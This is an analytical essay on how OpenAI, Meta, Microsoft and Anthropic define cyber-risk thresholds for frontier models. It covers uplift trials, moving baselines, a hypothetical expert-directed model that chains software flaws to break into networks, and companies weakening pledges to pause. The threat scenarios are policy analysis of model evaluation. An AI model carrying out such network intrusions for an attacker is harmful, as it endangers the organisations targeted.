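Measuring how much experts gain from a model would help. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials in which some people work with a model and others use existing tools such as search engines. The choice of measure matters in such a trial. Suppose 90 of 100 experts complete a practice intrusion without the model and 95 of 100 complete it with the model, but the time needed falls from 40 hours to 4. Each expert could then attempt ten times as many intrusions in the same period, and a trial that recorded only success rates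 would miss most of the uplift. Success rates are more informative for beginners, who mostly fail.

There is little public evidence of how much AI models add to an expert's work. The main tests behind Astra's Critical rating did not measure this because the model worked alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, cites working exploits that Anthropic's Mythos model produced for under $50 a run. That low price suggests large savings, but calculating uplift would require knowing what the same exploits would have cost an expert before.

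The spying group GTG-1002 shows that skilled attackers benefit from AI. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold at the time, so the case is not evidence that a threshold overlooked them. The possibility that thresholds may overlook skilled attackers seems the most serious of the unproven distortions.

### Old baselines and moving ones

The draft jailbreak scale is deliberately defined so that a rating falls as other tools catch up. Amazon's threshold would have the same effect because it counts only help beyond what other public tools provide.

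Meta avoids a shifting baseline by comparing a model with what attackers could do without any frontier AI. OpenAI is inconsistent. Its High threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, but its High threshold for cyber refers to "existing bottlenecks" and gives no date. Read literally, the cyber threshold would not count a model's ability to overcome a bottleneck if an earlier model had already removed it.

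OpenAI has not moved the threshold's baseline with each release. It began treating models as High in February 2026 and still gave that rating to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, after releasing several other High models. A moving baseline should have lowered the later ratings.

Rivals' models can influence safeguard decisions more easily than risk ratings. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI set strict conditions for weakening its requirements in response to a careless rival, but it lists no conditions for this routine comparison.

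One weakness of a fixed baseline is that every new model eventually clears it. Meta's first cyber test consists of simple hacking puzzles. Meta rates a model moderate or lower if, in every category, it has less than a 75 percent chance of solving a puzzle within ten attempts. That bar is low, because a model that solves a puzzle in only 13 percent of attempts has about a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten.

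Models improved quickly on such puzzles. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a similar exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. The exercise was OpenAI's own and may count attempts differently. Still, by the time Meta published its cutoff in April 2026, few leading models probably scored low enough to be excused.

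Meta planned for the possibility that a puzzle test is outdated. It runs harder tests on any model that reaches the cutoff, and it treats the model as High and does not deploy it until those tests are finished. An outdated puzzle test therefore creates extra work for Meta, which is much better than false reassurance.

### One model and three ratings

Suppose a skilled attacker directs a model against 100 well-defended company networks. The model finds dozens of previously unknown flaws in the software they run, each rated Medium in CVSS, and links three to five at a time to gain full control. The attacker chooses the targets, rejects bad plans and helps when the model gets stuck. Each attempt costs $300, compared with $60,000 for a human team, and 30 succeed. Beginners using the model fail to break into any network.

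| Company | Likely rating | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks but needs an expert's help, which seems to rule out Critical |
| Microsoft | Critical, or no clear match | Critical covers help for a "well-resourced and expert actor" with a novel strategy. High and Medium describe less skilled attackers |
| Meta | High, possibly Critical | The model makes a damaging break-in much cheaper. Critical depends partly on whether safeguards can contain the risk |

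The Microsoft result is the strangest because it depends on whether the model's strategy is new. Under the definitions the Frontier Model Forum published, a new strategy makes the model Critical, but a familiar one carried out 200 times more cheaply could leave it below Medium, since neither the High nor the Medium definition mentions experts. Microsoft's assessors would presumably use common sense, but the written definitions don't cover this case.

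Under OpenAI's framework, the hypothetical expert attacker's occasional advice keeps the model below Critical. If the attacker only had to name a goal, the model could reach Critical by devising a new strategy. The framework requires exploits "without human intervention", but OpenAI's September 1 summary describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step". The model might already meet this looser description, because the attacker advises it only occasionally.

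Meta's risk rating for a model depends on how Meta plans to release it. Meta rates a dangerous model High if it can keep the model behind effective safeguards. The same model could become Critical if Meta wanted to publish its weights and could not control how people used it. OpenAI, by contrast, rates a model Critical based on what the model can do, regardless of release plans.

The labels therefore distort comparisons between the three companies. "High" and "Critical" mean different things at each, so they can rate the same evidence differently even when they agree on the facts. The practical gap is smaller than the labels suggest, because OpenAI and Meta would both require safeguards before release. The difference matters more during development, when OpenAI requires much stronger precautions for a Critical model than for a High one.

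Even within OpenAI's own documents, the description of a cyber risk tier does not show which scale of harm it refers to. The Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes harms above 50 deaths or $1 billion, yet it describes its top cyber tier in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. OpenAI explains that the former sets out its legal duties and the latter its own approach.

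### The case for shared and changeable terms

A defender of the current thresholds could reply that shared terms make these differences visible. The UK's AI Security Institute could check Astra's Critical rating because OpenAI had published a definition. If companies each invented their own terms, their standards would differ just as much, and outsiders would find it harder to object. Critics can quote even a vague phrase such as "all severity levels".

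The companies can also correct mistakes far faster than the groups that wrote older scales did. The US government kept its CVSS deadlines for years after researchers criticized them, while OpenAI replaced its first framework after 16 months.

Meta's January 2026 wording required an "automated end-to-end compromise" of a network with best-practice security, a definition that the model directed by an expert might have escaped. Under the latest revision, from April, it is enough for an AI system to contribute substantially to breaking into a network with typical security, at much lower cost. The new version is narrower in one respect, because the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, but it is still a clear improvement for this imaginary model.

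On this view, the greater danger is too little lock-in, because a company that can easily repair a threshold can also easily remove an inconvenient one. Meta's revision also contains an example of this. Under version 1.1, Meta would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The matching sentence in version 2 omits those words. Meta still promises to continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so its duty may be much the same in practice. But its table of measures now refers to "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk, which leaves more room for judgment. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new framework as "more rigorous".

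The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". These four companies received the highest grades for their safety frameworks, from B- for Anthropic to C- for Meta, so even companies that took such policies seriously have retreated from them.

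| Revision | What counts as dangerous | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High expanded to cover automating ordinary attacks on a large scale; Low and Medium disappeared | No second rating with safeguards in place; requirements may change if a rival is careless |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The watched cyber ability apparently disappeared | Weaker commitment to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute |
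| Meta, April 2026 | Broader definition of a network attack, with a new condition about harm | "Stop development" removed from one key sentence |

Some reports have overstated these changes. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. The older limit applied to a model's rating with safeguards in place, so a very capable model with good enough safeguards could have passed under either version. But OpenAI did give up a fixed limit.

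Events after the institute finished collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, also complicate its argument. It had observed that no company was committing to pause first, but in August OpenAI paused part of its training without waiting for anyone else. Still, OpenAI chose how long the pause would last and what would end it, and no outside body could have made it wait longer.

The record so far supports the worry about too little lock-in more than the worry about too much. The phrase "all severity levels" appears in every published version of OpenAI's framework, but the promises around it have changed. David's account of the keyboard suggests that this is because few outsiders have built anything that depends on a company's promise to pause, so the company can rewrite it alone. Changing CVSS, by contrast, disrupts other people's work, because thousands of tools, contracts and databases depend on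 it.

That may be changing, because OpenAI has now put its cyber wording into a document that serves legal purposes in California and Europe. If it redefined Critical, it would have to reconcile two documents. This could keep OpenAI from quietly rewriting useful commitments, but it could also preserve a phrase that nobody has defined.

The definitions should be open to revision, because the tests behind them become outdated within months. OpenAI and Meta both promise to review their policies at least once a year, though OpenAI's published version still dates from April 2025. During the change to CVSS version 4.0, many software flaws have carried both an old score and a new one. OpenAI could follow this precedent by rating its next few models under both the April 2025 definitions and whatever replaces them. Most of the testing would be the same, and readers could see whether a lower rating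 came from a less dangerous model or from a new definition.
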